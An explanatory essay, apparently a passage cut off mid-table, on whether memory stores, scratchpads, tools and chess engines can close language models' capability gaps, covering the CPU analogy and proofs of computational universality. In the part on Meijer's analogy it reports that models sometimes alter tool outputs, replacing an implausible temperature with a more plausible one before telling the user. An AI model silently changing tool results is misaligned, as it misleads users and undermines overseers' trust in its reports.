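# Whether external modules such as memory, scratchpads and chess engines would close the capability gaps of language models

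## Language models and the modules that can be attached to them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions and reason through problems. These models can write software, translate and answer questions, but they lack some abilities that a competent person has. For example, a new employee learns from the mistakes of the first week, whereas a language model in ordinary use retains nothing from one session to the next. Engineers often respond by connecting the model to modules, which are components outside the network that the model can write to, read from or call. Examples include a notebook file, a searchable archive, a calculator and a chess engine.

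Some people see the remaining capability gaps as engineering problems that the right modules, well connected, will solve. Others think some gaps would remain however many modules were attached, because modules supply answers or notes but not understanding, learning or judgement. Which view is right depends largely on how the models and modules work.

### How a model produces text

Software first splits text into tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a few characters. A network then processes the tokens through layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and developers normally don't change them after that. Whatever a model can state about the French Revolution without looking it up comes from the weights.

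A forward pass is one run of the network from its first layer to its last. It takes in all the text so far, as tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, and gives a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Given "The capital of Peru is", one pass puts most of the probability on "Lima", and the next pass starts from "The capital of Peru is Lima". A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, and software could recompute anything carried over between passes from the text.

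A language model uses the same number of layers in every pass, whether the next token is obvious or depends on a long calculation. A model that must answer in a single pass therefore cannot spend more computation on a harder problem, and *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributes part of the trouble that models had with arithmetic to this limit.

The model's context window is the text it can read at once. This includes the user's messages, any accompanying instructions and documents, and everything the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory. The Claude models of late 2026 have windows of one million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Accuracy and recall fall as the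 window fills. When a conversation nears the limit, the application can ask the model to summarize the conversation and then replace it with the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and it may lose details.

### What remains when a session ends

When a session ends, the context is lost and the model's weights are the same as before the session began. A chat seems continuous only because the application resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message, and a new conversation starts without the old one.

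If a user explains how a firm numbers its invoices, the model applies the rule for the rest of the session because the explanation is in its context. A new session starts without the explanation unless the user or some software saved it and puts it back. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways of doing this in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. People write files of standing instructions, and the model writes its own notes from the corrections it receives. Claude Code loads both into the context of later sessions. A developer can also change the model's weights by training it again, but ordinary use does not trigger this training.

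### How modules connect to the model

The simplest module is a scratchpad, also called a chain of thought. The model writes intermediate steps as text and then reads them back. Nye and colleagues trained models to write out addition the way children learn it at school. To add 29 and 57, the model writes the problem with a carry of 0, then a line for 9 + 7, which gives 6 and a carry of 1, then a line for 2 + 5 + 1, which gives 8 and no carry, and finally the answer, 86. The model doesn't have to do the whole sum in a single pass, and it writes down the carry so that later passes can read it. Nye and colleagues also expected writing to limit the build-up of small errors, because each step ends in a definite token.

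A scratchpad needs no outside program. It takes up room in the context window, as do the "thinking" tokens that current Claude models write before they answer. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory and notes that it has no built-in check on whether each step follows from the previous one.

A retrieval store keeps text outside the context window and returns parts of it on request. To fill the store, software divides documents into passages, and a separate network, the encoder, turns each passage d into a vector D(d), a list of numbers. Training shapes the encoder so that a question and the passages relevant to it get vectors pointing in similar directions. An encoder also turns each incoming question q into a vector Q(q), and the software finds the K passages with the highest inner product Q(q) · D(d), which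 is the sum of the products of matching entries. It then adds these passages to the model's input along with the question. A question about shipping to Norway can bring up a passage on "Nordic orders", although the two share almost no words. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and used an index of Wikipedia as the store. *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) describes the encoders and the search in more detail.

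External memory, a store that keeps text between sessions, can also work without vectors. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that the model lists, opens, edits and deletes by writing commands. In the worked example, a user wants help with a customer's complaint. The model lists the directory, opens a file of service guidelines, and finds the rule that staff address customers by their first names. The model uses the file names to decide what to read, whereas a vector store retrieves text by similarity. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for the model to look through the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might disappear at any moment.

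The model can also call programs, known as tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) counts a program as a tool only if it runs outside the model and the model itself generates the call and its inputs. Tools can fetch information (today's weather), act on the world (sending an email) or compute (a calculator), and a search engine both fetches and computes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It writes a request in a set format, other software carries out the request, and the result comes back into the conversation.

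*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. A tool consists of a name n, a description d, a list of parameters p and a program e. The model's context contains n, d and p but never e. Given a user's query q and a set of tools T, the model generates text that may include a call c, consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. Software then computes the result r = e(arguments) and appends it to the context, and the model continues from P(· | q, T, c, r). The result of a chess engine's long search therefore enters the network as a few more input tokens, which it processes in the same way as the tokens the user typed.

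A model can learn the format of a call from instructions in its context or from training. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) did this training with only a handful of human examples. They had a model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and measured the model's error in predicting the following words under three conditions: with no call, with the call alone, and with the call and its result. They kept a call in the training text if the error with its result was lower than the smaller of the other two errors by at least a set threshold. After training on that text, the model could write "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", call a calculator on 400 / 1400, receive 0.29 and continue with "29%".

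A module's usefulness depends heavily on whether the model passes it the right inputs. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) connected a calculator to a model with seven billion weights and trained the system only to extract the numbers and the operation from a question. After training on one-digit numbers, it answered additions of up to nine digits without a mistake, since the calculator did the arithmetic. But after training on numbers written as digits, it answered only 15.6% of questions correctly when the test spelled the numbers out as words. All the errors came from passing the calculator the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

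The scaffold, also called a harness, is the ordinary code that joins these parts. It sends the model the context and the tool descriptions. If the output contains a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the longer context back. It repeats this until the model produces an answer without a tool call or the loop reaches a limit.

### One chess move, step by step

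A user describes an endgame at move 40 and asks for Black's best move. White has a king on h1, a rook on e6 and pawns on b2, b4, c4, f5, g4 and h3. Black has a king on f4, a rook on d2 and pawns on e4 and f6. The scaffold has already added a description of a tool to the context. The tool takes a chess position and returns a move.

The model generates a call to that tool, and for the argument it writes the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), the standard one-line code for a chess position:

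`8/8/4Rp2/5P2/1PP1pkP1/7P/1P1r4/7K b - - 0 40`

The code lists the board's ranks from the eighth to the first. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares, so `4Rp2` means four empty squares, a white rook, a black pawn and two more empty squares. The `b` means it is Black's turn. The dashes mean that neither castling nor en passant capture is available, and the last two numbers give the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move and the current move number. The model generates the code one token at a time, with one forward pass per token. FEN suits engines because it is exact, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that it doesn't include the game's history, so an engine cannot use it to determine whether the position has occurred before.

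The scaffold extracts the string from the call and passes it to Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human player. The *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) defines the protocol for such engines, which communicate entirely through text commands. The scaffold sends `position fen` followed by the string, and then `go movetime 1000`, which gives the engine one second. *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021) prints a real run on this position. Stockfish had examined 143,187 positions after 40 milliseconds, reported a forced mate in three, and returned `bestmove f4g3`.

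The scaffold appends the move, `f4g3`, and the mate score to the context and calls the model again. Over its next passes, the model writes that Black should play the king to g3, with mate in three. That output contains no module call, so the loop ends and the user gets the reply.

Stockfish gives an evaluation and a best move but doesn't explain them, according to its developers' FAQ, so any explanation of why the king move wins has to come from the model. The developers also wrote the engine on the assumption that the FEN it receives is correct, so an impossible position may crash it. If the model puts a pawn on the wrong square and the position is still legal, the engine returns a good move for a different position, and the scaffold passes that move on unless someone has built in a way to catch the error. The session leaves the model's weights unchanged. Hallinan and colleagues used much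 the same arrangement with OpenAI's GPT-5, but let the model choose among several engines of differing quality at each turn.

### How the add-ons developed

Retrieval in the form described above dates from 2020, and the scratchpad of Nye and colleagues followed in 2021. In May 2022, AI21 Labs published MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), in which a small neural network, the router, sent each question to the most suitable module. Meta's Toolformer followed in February 2023 with a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. In its tests, the model could make at most one call per input. That spring, looping agents, which are scaffolds that call a model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, drew wide attention. *Language model cognitive architecture*, an entry on the AI discussion forum LessWrong, names AutoGPT as the best known. By late 2026, leading products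 include such modules as standard. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and publishes ready-made tool formats for memory, shell commands, file editing and control of a desktop or browser. It has also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those formats, so Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent tools that customers design. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a public beta of cross-session memory for agents that Anthropic hosts.

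## The argument that add-ons can fill the gaps

The view that modules can close the remaining capability gaps rests on five premises, which few of its supporters set out in one place:

1. General ability breaks down into separable faculties, such as language, memory, planning and perception.
2. A language model supplies the core of general ability, and people can name the other faculties it lacks.
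3. A module that exchanges text with the model can supply each missing faculty.
4. The model can tell when to call a module, put the right question to it and use the answer.
5. A system with all the faculties has general ability in the sense that matters.

A capability gap is an engineering gap if someone can close it by connecting known components to an existing kind of model, and a fundamental gap otherwise. If all five premises are true, every remaining gap is an engineering gap. If any of them is false, some gaps may stay open, but modules can still be worth having. For example, a calculator fixes arithmetic even if no module can supply judgement.

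### Herd's list of missing faculties

In 2023 Seth Herd, who had studied the brain's executive function for about 20 years, compared a language model to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no goal-directed agency, executive function, episodic memory (memory of particular events) or sensory processing. Executive function is people's control over their own thinking, such as when they reconsider a plan or notice that they are repeating themselves. Herd thought existing software already provided a rough form of each missing faculty.

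The agent AutoGPT divided a user's goal into subgoals. It called the model to work on a subgoal, called it again to judge whether the work was complete, and then either retried or moved on. It saved text from earlier steps and later put the closest matches back into the context. HuggingGPT, from the same period, let ChatGPT choose among other neural networks that could find objects in images, interpret sound or generate pictures.

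Herd also argued that the faculties strengthen one another. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. An extra call to the model, serving as executive function, identifies which part of the task went wrong. If the order failed, the scaffold can search the memory store for earlier orders on similar websites. If the agent never found the product, the scaffold can search for times when a hairbrush was listed under another name. The diagnosis makes the memory search more precise, and the recalled episodes give the agent something new to try. If Herd is right, testing one module at a time will underestimate what several can do together. However, a wrong diagnosis can also lead the scaffold to retrieve the wrong memories.

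There was little evidence for this in 2023, and Herd acknowledged that nobody had tested AutoGPT's memory much. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or wandered from its goal, which Herd compared to the behavior of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia. As simple fixes, Herd proposed asking the model whether its recent steps looked repetitive and regularly putting the long-term goal back into the context. Herd also conceded that larger models might overtake this approach if it ran into unforeseen difficulties.

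### The argument in its simplest form

OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins in March 2023. In an online discussion of the plugins, one commenter argued that ChatGPT's weak arithmetic and spatial reasoning don't matter if it can identify the tasks it does badly and pass them to programs that do them well. It could send mathematics to Wolfram Alpha, look up missing facts with a search engine and request pictures from an image generator. A chess program would be easy to add because a simple notation for moves already exists. The commenter compared this to the brain, where conscious thought often receives only a result, such as a feeling that something is dangerous, without access to the process that produced it.

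This version depends mostly on premise 4. Its proponent conceded that ChatGPT did not always know which aid to call or how to use the result, but supposed that more training would solve the problem. Another participant pointed out that a model that misunderstands a tool's description will keep making the same mistake, because it doesn't learn from the failure. An employee who misreads a scanner manual usually needs correcting only once. Most users can't train a model on tool calls as developers can, so when they add a new tool, success depends on how the model interprets the description.

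Some people in the industry would shrink the model and rely even more on modules. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described an ideal system as a very small model with superhuman reasoning, a context of one trillion tokens and access to every conceivable tool. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that researchers should find ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. Karpathy suspects that memorized knowledge can get in the way. When he was writing a small chatbot program with an unusual design, coding models kept trying to replace a custom routine with the standard one found all over the internet.

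A core with little knowledge would have its own trouble meeting premise 4. A doctor has to know a lot of medicine to think of looking up a rare disease, and a model that had lost most of its facts might similarly fail to search for the right things. Neither Altman nor Karpathy says how much knowledge the core would need to keep.

### The model as one part of a mind

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a fuller case for the first three premises. Buckner points out that nearly all empiricist philosophers since Aristotle have divided the mind into faculties, usually including perception, memory, imagination, attention, reflection, will and sympathy, and traces many faults of language models to lacking such faculties. For example, a chatbot can reply angrily to an insult, but none of the anger remains if the insult is deleted from its context. A memory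 module could make its judgements more consistent over time, and an imagination module could help it plan for situations it has never met.

Buckner proposes that the language model do for the other modules what inner speech does for people. Children learning to tie their shoes often recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which helps them remember the order of the steps and stay focused. Adults also seem to use inner speech to combine information. In one experiment, adults who had to keep repeating distractor sentences got worse at orienting themselves when they had to combine the shape of a space with other cues. If words carry information between people's mental faculties, text might do the same between modules.

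Buckner's best example is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. One network described the scene in words, another reported whether an action had succeeded, and a language model planned the next step. All their text went into a shared context. In one test, a person asked the system to move all the blocks into mismatching bowls. According to the scene description, each block was in the bowl of its own color, so the language model set the goal of putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, the red one in the yellow bowl and the blue one in the red bowl. It then issued one instruction at a time. In another test, the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted that the action had failed because of its weight. The model proposed finding a lighter block. The researchers had connected existing networks without extensive further training, so this is good evidence for premise 3 in a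 simple setting.

A module that communicates in text can pass on only what text can express. A few words can describe colored blocks in bowls almost completely, but they can't describe a crumpled shirt well enough for a robot to fold it. In some of the systems Buckner favors, the parts are also trained together, so that each adapts to the others. The success of these systems would support the division into faculties, but not the claim that engineers can add missing faculties to a model that has already been trained.

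Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, compare a language model to procedural memory, which lets a practiced pianist play without thinking about each finger. They say the model lacks semantic memory, an organized store of facts and concepts, and associative learning, which links actions to their outcomes. Procedural memory works well in what psychologists call kind environments, where rules are stable and feedback is clear, but badly in wicked ones, where rules shift and feedback is ambiguous. For example, a customer who leaves an online shop after seeing some recommendations may be annoyed, distracted or undecided, and a model that handles each session separately cannot find out which.

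Wheeler and Jeunen do not think retrieval is enough, because the retrieved passages are fixed text. If a customer's file holds an early delivery estimate and a later one that contradicts it, retrieval doesn't reconcile them. They propose a separate program, the learner, which tracks the messages, times and channels that work for each customer. The learner can use Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a probability distribution for how well each option works. It draws a random value from each distribution, tries the option with the highest value, and updates that option's distribution with the result. Options with little evidence have wide distributions, so they sometimes draw the highest value and get tried. If a customer's tastes change, the options that used to work stop earning rewards and the learner starts exploring again. The learner adds its conclusions as text at the start of the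 language model's prompt, and the model writes the message.

All the learning in this design happens outside the language model, whose weights never change. The learner can find out that a customer responds to short messages on Friday afternoons, but only because someone gave it message lengths and sending times as options, whereas a new employee might notice something nobody had listed. Wheeler and Jeunen do not report a test of the design, and they acknowledge that the parts would need coordinating and that errors could pass between them. They also want the language model to be one component among several, rather than in charge and calling the other modules, as premises 2 and 4 assume.

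### Whether the missing faculties make a list

Writers who agree that faculties are missing do not agree on which ones.

| Source | What the language model supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Herd | Automatic language processing | Goal-directed agency, executive function, episodic memory, sensory processing |
| Buckner | Language, used as inner speech | Memory of its own past, stable senses, lasting goals, a workspace for mental images, emotional reactions, executive function |
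| Wheeler and Jeunen | Procedural memory | Semantic memory, associative learning |
| Karpathy, interviewed by Patel | Something like the cortex, including the prefrontal cortex, and a little of the basal ganglia | A counterpart to the hippocampus (memory), the amygdala (emotion and instinct) and other old parts of the brain |

Some form of memory appears in every row, but the lists have little else in common. Some gaps have no obvious module to fill them. People often say that models lack judgement or insight, and these words may cover many different abilities. Engineers know roughly what a memory store should do, but nobody can specify a judgement module that well. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for memory than for the whole difference between models and people.

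Some evidence suggests that a model can be weak in one faculty and strong in another, as premise 1 requires. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. When the models received the same puzzles as text descriptions, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and they did better than most people. Their reasoning was good enough, but poor perception had lowered their scores. A module that turned the pictures into accurate descriptions would have closed this gap.

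Learning on the job is arguably harder to separate from other abilities and hand to one module, because it happens throughout the work. A programmer who finishes one part of a large project has usually learned something about the rest, perhaps a quirk of the existing code or a handy way to test it. Twenty such discoveries may lead the programmer to rethink the whole design. If a scaffold gives each part to a separate agent and discards the agent's context afterwards, the parts get done but the discoveries are lost. The agents could write reports, but they can only report details they recognize as important, and a detail's importance often becomes clear only later.

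### The comparison with people

Supporters of add-ons often point out that people depend on aids too. Most adults can multiply two four-digit numbers with a pencil and few can do it in their heads, but nobody concludes that those who need the pencil don't know how to multiply. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives a formal reason for this judgment. It defines the intelligence density of a system S as log N(S) / C(S), where N(S) is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C(S) is the length of its full description, including its program and stored data. By the paper's criterion, a system knows a subject if N grows without limit as the problems get larger while C stays the same. The rules of long multiplication meet this criterion because the same few rules work for numbers of any length, whereas a multiplication table must get longer to cover longer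 numbers.

C leaves out the working memory that a system uses while it runs. By this definition, a person who needs paper to multiply, or a model that needs a scratchpad, can still know multiplication. A calculator differs because it contains the rules of multiplication. The comparison with a person using pencil and paper therefore supports the scratchpad better than it supports the calculator or the chess engine, although people use those too.

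Aids can also change what a task requires. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, take this idea from the psychologist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy task of reading it, without improving anyone's memory. Zhou and colleagues identify three weaknesses of language models and match each to an aid. Models lose track of work between sessions, so they need a memory store. They work out long procedures afresh each time, with varying results, so they need skills, which are written instructions they can reuse. Their interactions with tools and other agents break down easily, so they need protocols, which are fixed formats for requests and replies.

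A programming agent working on a large codebase shows how these aids work together. Without them, it has to keep the structure of the code, the project's conventions and the state of its own work in one long prompt. The aids let it read the project's notes, follow a written procedure for running the tests and send requests in a format that software can check. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes of this kind, made around an unchanged model. They also note that memories and skills share the context window, so loading more of one leaves less room for the other.

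The comparison with people fits premise 4 less well. A person who keeps a notebook generally knows what is in it and when to open it, and remembers some of it without looking. *The Library Theorem* (2026) analyzes models connected to an indexed store of files, and in its analysis the benefit depends on the model consulting the store. A model that answers from its weights instead, because it can already produce an answer, gets nothing from the index and keeps all its old limitations.

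Writers who draw on the comparison also differ over premise 5. *The Library Theorem* treats a model with an indexed store as a new cognitive system whose reasoning ability lies partly in the store. This follows the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. Zhou and colleagues take practical guidance from the same tradition but do not commit to its claims about minds. They judge an aid by whether it makes the whole system more reliable and easier to control, which may be all that an employer who wants accurate accounts needs.

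### What "fundamental" can mean

People who call a gap fundamental may have any of five obstacles in mind, and modules can get around some of them.

The obstacle may be computability, meaning that no algorithm for the task exists. Choi uses a standard example, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. No program can calculate K(x) for every string. If one could, a second program could include it, go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity was greater than the second program's own length. The second program would then be shorter than the shortest program that prints that string, which is a contradiction. No module can remove this obstacle, but it doesn't separate models from people, since a person following an exact procedure faces it too.

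The obstacle may be the architecture. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computing steps can follow one another. Suppose a text lists a thousand swaps among five cups and the model must say in a single pass where each cup ends up. Complexity theorists generally believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. With a scratchpad, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, and the task becomes easy. The gap is therefore fundamental only for a single pass, and a scratchpad makes it an engineering problem. Wheeler and Jeunen similarly call the lack of memory inherent in the model's design, then propose modules to supply that memory.

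Fixed weights are another obstacle. Karpathy told Patel that a person's day resembles a context window filling up, and that during sleep the brain distills some of what happened into its own connections. Language models have no equivalent step. A module can save a record of the day and return it later, but it doesn't change the model's weights. This matters most for skills that are hard to put into words, such as riding a bicycle, where reading notes may not be enough to learn the skill.

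Sometimes a network could do a task but training fails to find the right weights, and the gap can look permanent until someone finds a better starting point. Karpathy worked on Universe, an early OpenAI project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents started by pressing keys and clicking more or less at random. They almost never earned a reward, so they had little to learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting from a language model, which already has a useful representation of the world.

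Finally, people may mean only that closing the gap needs a research breakthrough. Khoja and Hiscott say this about continual learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge and skills during use and keep them. This claim concerns what researchers currently know how to do. It gives no reason to think the gap can't be closed, and the breakthrough might be a new module, a new training method or a different kind of network.

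### Three grades of difficulty

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances in AI into three grades. Business-as-usual research and engineering makes steady improvements with known methods. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. A paradigm shift changes the whole field, as did pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Khoja and Hiscott then grade the weaknesses that GPT-4 and GPT-5 showed on a test of general intelligence published by Khoja, Dan Hendrycks and others.

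Khoja and Hiscott graded nearly everything as routine, including visual reasoning, hearing, speed, working memory for images and sounds, and the tendency to state false facts. They relied mostly on recent trends. For example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on one set of spatial puzzles, and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. The human average was 88.9%. They had less evidence for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether events in a video were physically possible, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that progress there may need more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to bring large improvements. Their grades are forecasts, and this one rests on a general expectation that better models improve at most things.

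They graded only one weakness, long-term memory storage, as needing a standard breakthrough, and none as needing a paradigm shift. They equated long-term memory storage with continual learning. They argued that long context windows can give a false impression of long-term memory, but that relying on them becomes impractical over weeks or months. They called for a dedicated solution and suggested that it might involve lasting changes to the weights.

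Khoja and Hiscott are optimistic about closing the gaps, but their grading only partly supports the add-on argument. Better training could deliver most of the routine improvements without any new module, and lasting changes to the weights would alter the model itself rather than add a module to it. Herd thought ordinary software had already begun to supply memory. Khoja and Hiscott also expect the memory gap to close, but they think existing components won't be enough.

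### Which tests bear on which premise

Premise 3 is the easiest to test, because researchers can attach a module and measure what changes. The researcher Beren Millidge has developed a comparison between a language model and a computer's processor that is relevant to the premise in principle. If a model with enough external memory can run any program, it can compute anything a computer can. Scratchpad experiments test whether models get past the limit on serial depth in practice. The premise is most in doubt when it comes to learning, and experiments with external memory can test whether notes can substitute for learning when the model's weights stay fixed.

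Chess engines are relevant to premises 3 and 5. Because the engine plays better than any person, the quality of the module isn't in question, and researchers can look at what the model has gained besides the move. Whether a tool-assisted ability counts as the model's own concerns only premise 5, and the answer depends partly on what someone wants the ability for.

Long tasks with many modules test premises 1 and 4 together. If an agent has a good module for every step and still fails, it may have called the modules badly, or the task may not divide into steps that modules can handle. Such failures also bear on premise 2, because they may expose a missing faculty that nobody had listed.

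## The "universal CPU" analogy and what computational universality proves

One defense of premise 3 concerns external modules in general. It compares a language model to a computer's central processing unit (CPU), which can do very little by itself but can carry out any algorithm when given memory and the right program. If the comparison holds, every ability the model lacks might be due only to missing memory or software, and engineers know how to add both.

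The phrase "universal CPU" combines an analogy with a mathematical claim. The analogy compares a language model and its modules to the parts of a computer. The claim concerns computational universality, the ability to carry out any algorithm given the right program and unlimited memory and time. In January 2023, Dale Schuurmans's *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* gave a language model the role of the CPU and proved that one existing model was universal when it had an external memory. Beren Millidge's *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* set out the analogy in more detail in April 2023. Neither used the phrase "universal CPU", and it is unclear who first did.

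### The parts of a natural language computer

Millidge argued that the builders of early agents had reinvented the von Neumann architecture, the usual computer design, in which a processor works on instructions and data from a common memory. The language model corresponds to the CPU, because it turns text into other text as a CPU turns bits into other bits. The remaining parts correspond as follows.

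| Part of a computer | What it does | Counterpart in a scaffolded model |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Carries out operations | Language model |
| Working memory (RAM) | Holds the data in current use | Context window |
| Disk | Holds far more data, with slower access | Vector store |
| Memory controller | Fetches data for the processor | Search that selects passages from the store |
| Drivers | Let the processor operate printers, screens and other devices | Plugins and other tools |
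| Program | Sets the order of operations | Scaffold |

A scaffold can summarize a book too long for the model's context window. It keeps the book on "disk", loads each chapter into its own context and asks the model to summarize it, then loads all the summaries and asks for a summary of those. No chapter summary depends on another, so the scaffold can request them all at once, whereas a classical CPU takes its instructions one after another.

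Millidge proposed measuring such systems in natural language operations. One operation is a single task for the model, such as summarizing a chapter, and takes very roughly 100 tokens of output. In 2023, GPT-4 performed about one operation a second and GPT-3.5 Turbo about ten, while a CPU performs billions of arithmetic operations a second. But this comparison understates what language models do, since no single arithmetic operation can summarize a chapter. Millidge also compared GPT-4's context window of about 8,000 tokens to the memory of an early 1980s home computer. Current Claude models have context windows more than 100 times as large.

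Some parts of the analogy are loose. One commenter thought the context window was less like RAM than like a CPU's registers, the few slots it can use directly, because a CPU has to load data from RAM before working on it. The commenter also objected to treating a token as one bit, since choosing among 10,000 to 100,000 possible tokens takes 13 to 17 bits. Millidge agreed that registers might be the better match and that neither tokens nor bits were quite the right unit.

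Millidge also conceded larger differences from a CPU. The model's operations are slow, expensive and unreliable. They are also underspecified, since a request for a summary has many acceptable answers and no defined best one. The same request can produce different text on different occasions. Programmers can build complicated software on a CPU because they can trust each instruction completely, and Millidge expected natural language computers to need some form of error correction before anyone could build as much on them. One advantage of these computers is that they have no fixed list of instructions, so a user can ask for almost any operation that words can describe.

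The computer scientist Erik Meijer draws the analogy differently in *Virtual Machinations*. The context window is still the RAM, and retrieval works like virtual memory, which moves data between disk and RAM as programs need it. But the tools are the instruction set, and the model is only the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instruction will come next. Unlike an ordinary branch predictor, which makes guesses about an existing program, the model makes up the program as it goes, one tool call at a time.

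This version of the analogy led Meijer to a practical fix for models that alter tool results. If a weather tool returns a temperature of 10,000°F, the model may report a more plausible 100°F to the user, whereas a CPU would process the value as given. Meijer's fix is modeled on CPU registers. The scaffold stores the tool's result under a name, gives the model only the name, and fills in the value when the answer reaches the user. This prevents the model from altering the number, but also from reasoning about it unless the scaffold reveals it.

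### A language model inside a Turing machine

The CPU analogy alone does not prove that a model can run every program. *GPT Is Becoming a Turing Machine*, by Jojic, Wang and Jojic, describes prompts that made GPT-3 family models execute programs with loops, including several algorithms from computer science courses. A proof has to cover every program, not just the ones tested, and it relies on Alan Turing's mathematical model of computing.

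A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. Its rules have the form f(q, σ) = (σ′, m, q′). When the machine reads the symbol σ in state q, it replaces σ with σ′, moves the head one cell in direction m, and changes to state q′. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a suitable description of that machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, Turing machines can carry out every procedure that any computer can. A system can therefore be proved universal by showing that it can imitate one universal Turing machine exactly.

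A language model without extra memory can't do this. If it always chooses the most probable token and reads at most N tokens, it has a finite number of possible inputs and one output for each. Schuurmans notes that this makes it equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. For example, no finite automaton can check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, because the number of open brackets can exceed its number of states.

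Schuurmans removed this limit by adding a memory that stores text under names. One entry, called `op`, contains the next prompt. A short program fetches that prompt, fills in any stored values the prompt refers to, sends it to the model, and stores whatever values the model's output assigns. The program repeats these steps until `op` contains the word "halt". Schuurmans restricted the program to text handling that a finite automaton could do, so that the universality couldn't come from the program itself.

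The machine to imitate was U₁₅,₂, a very small universal Turing machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, named A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. Each prompt begins with the same worked examples. Suppose that the machine is in state A with its head at cell 42, which contains 0. The rule is f(A, 0) = (0, right, B). Once the program has inserted the 0, the end of the prompt amounts to this: the result is "write 0, move right, go to B", but if 0 equals 1, the result is "write 1, move right, stay in A". The model has to work out that 0 does not equal 1, and it outputs:

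`op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`

The program puts the prompt for state B into `op`, writes 0 in cell 42 and increases the head position `i` from 42 to 43. If cell 43 also contains 0, the next rule is f(B, 0) = (1, right, C). The model outputs the matching line, and the program writes 1 in cell 43, moves to cell 44 and loads the prompt for state C.

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29 on Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without changing the weights and with the random choice of tokens turned off. The model answered every prompt correctly. Each step of any computation uses one of these prompts, so the 29 checks prove that the imitation is exact for computations of every length.

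Flan-U-PaLM only had to copy values and evaluate one condition at a time, and even this took some effort. Schuurmans had no success with some other models and could not get reliable answers to if-then-else statements, which programmers learn in their first lessons. A model can therefore be universal and still bad at simple reasoning.

### Universality without a separate memory

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, thought the earlier result was weaker than it could be because outside code did part of the computation. They replaced the memory with a single string of symbols. At each step, the model reads the first two symbols, its output goes to the end of the string, and the window moves forward by one symbol. In normal generation, by contrast, the next token goes directly after the text the model has just read.

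This procedure is a Lag system, a type of computing machine that Wang described in 1963. Each rule has the form x₁x₂ → y. The system reads the first two symbols, appends y to the end and deletes the first symbol. A Turing machine's head can move both ways along its tape, but a Lag system always works from front to back. Schuurmans and colleagues solved this by treating the string as a circular queue and marking the symbol where the head is.

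One simple set of rules moves the mark left. The system appends a copy of the first symbol and marks the copy only if the second symbol is marked. An asterisk below shows the mark, which starts on c.

| Step | First two symbols | Symbol appended | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | a b c* d |
| 1 | a b | a | b c* d a |
| 2 | b c* | b* | c* d a b* |
| 3 | c* d | c | d a b* c |
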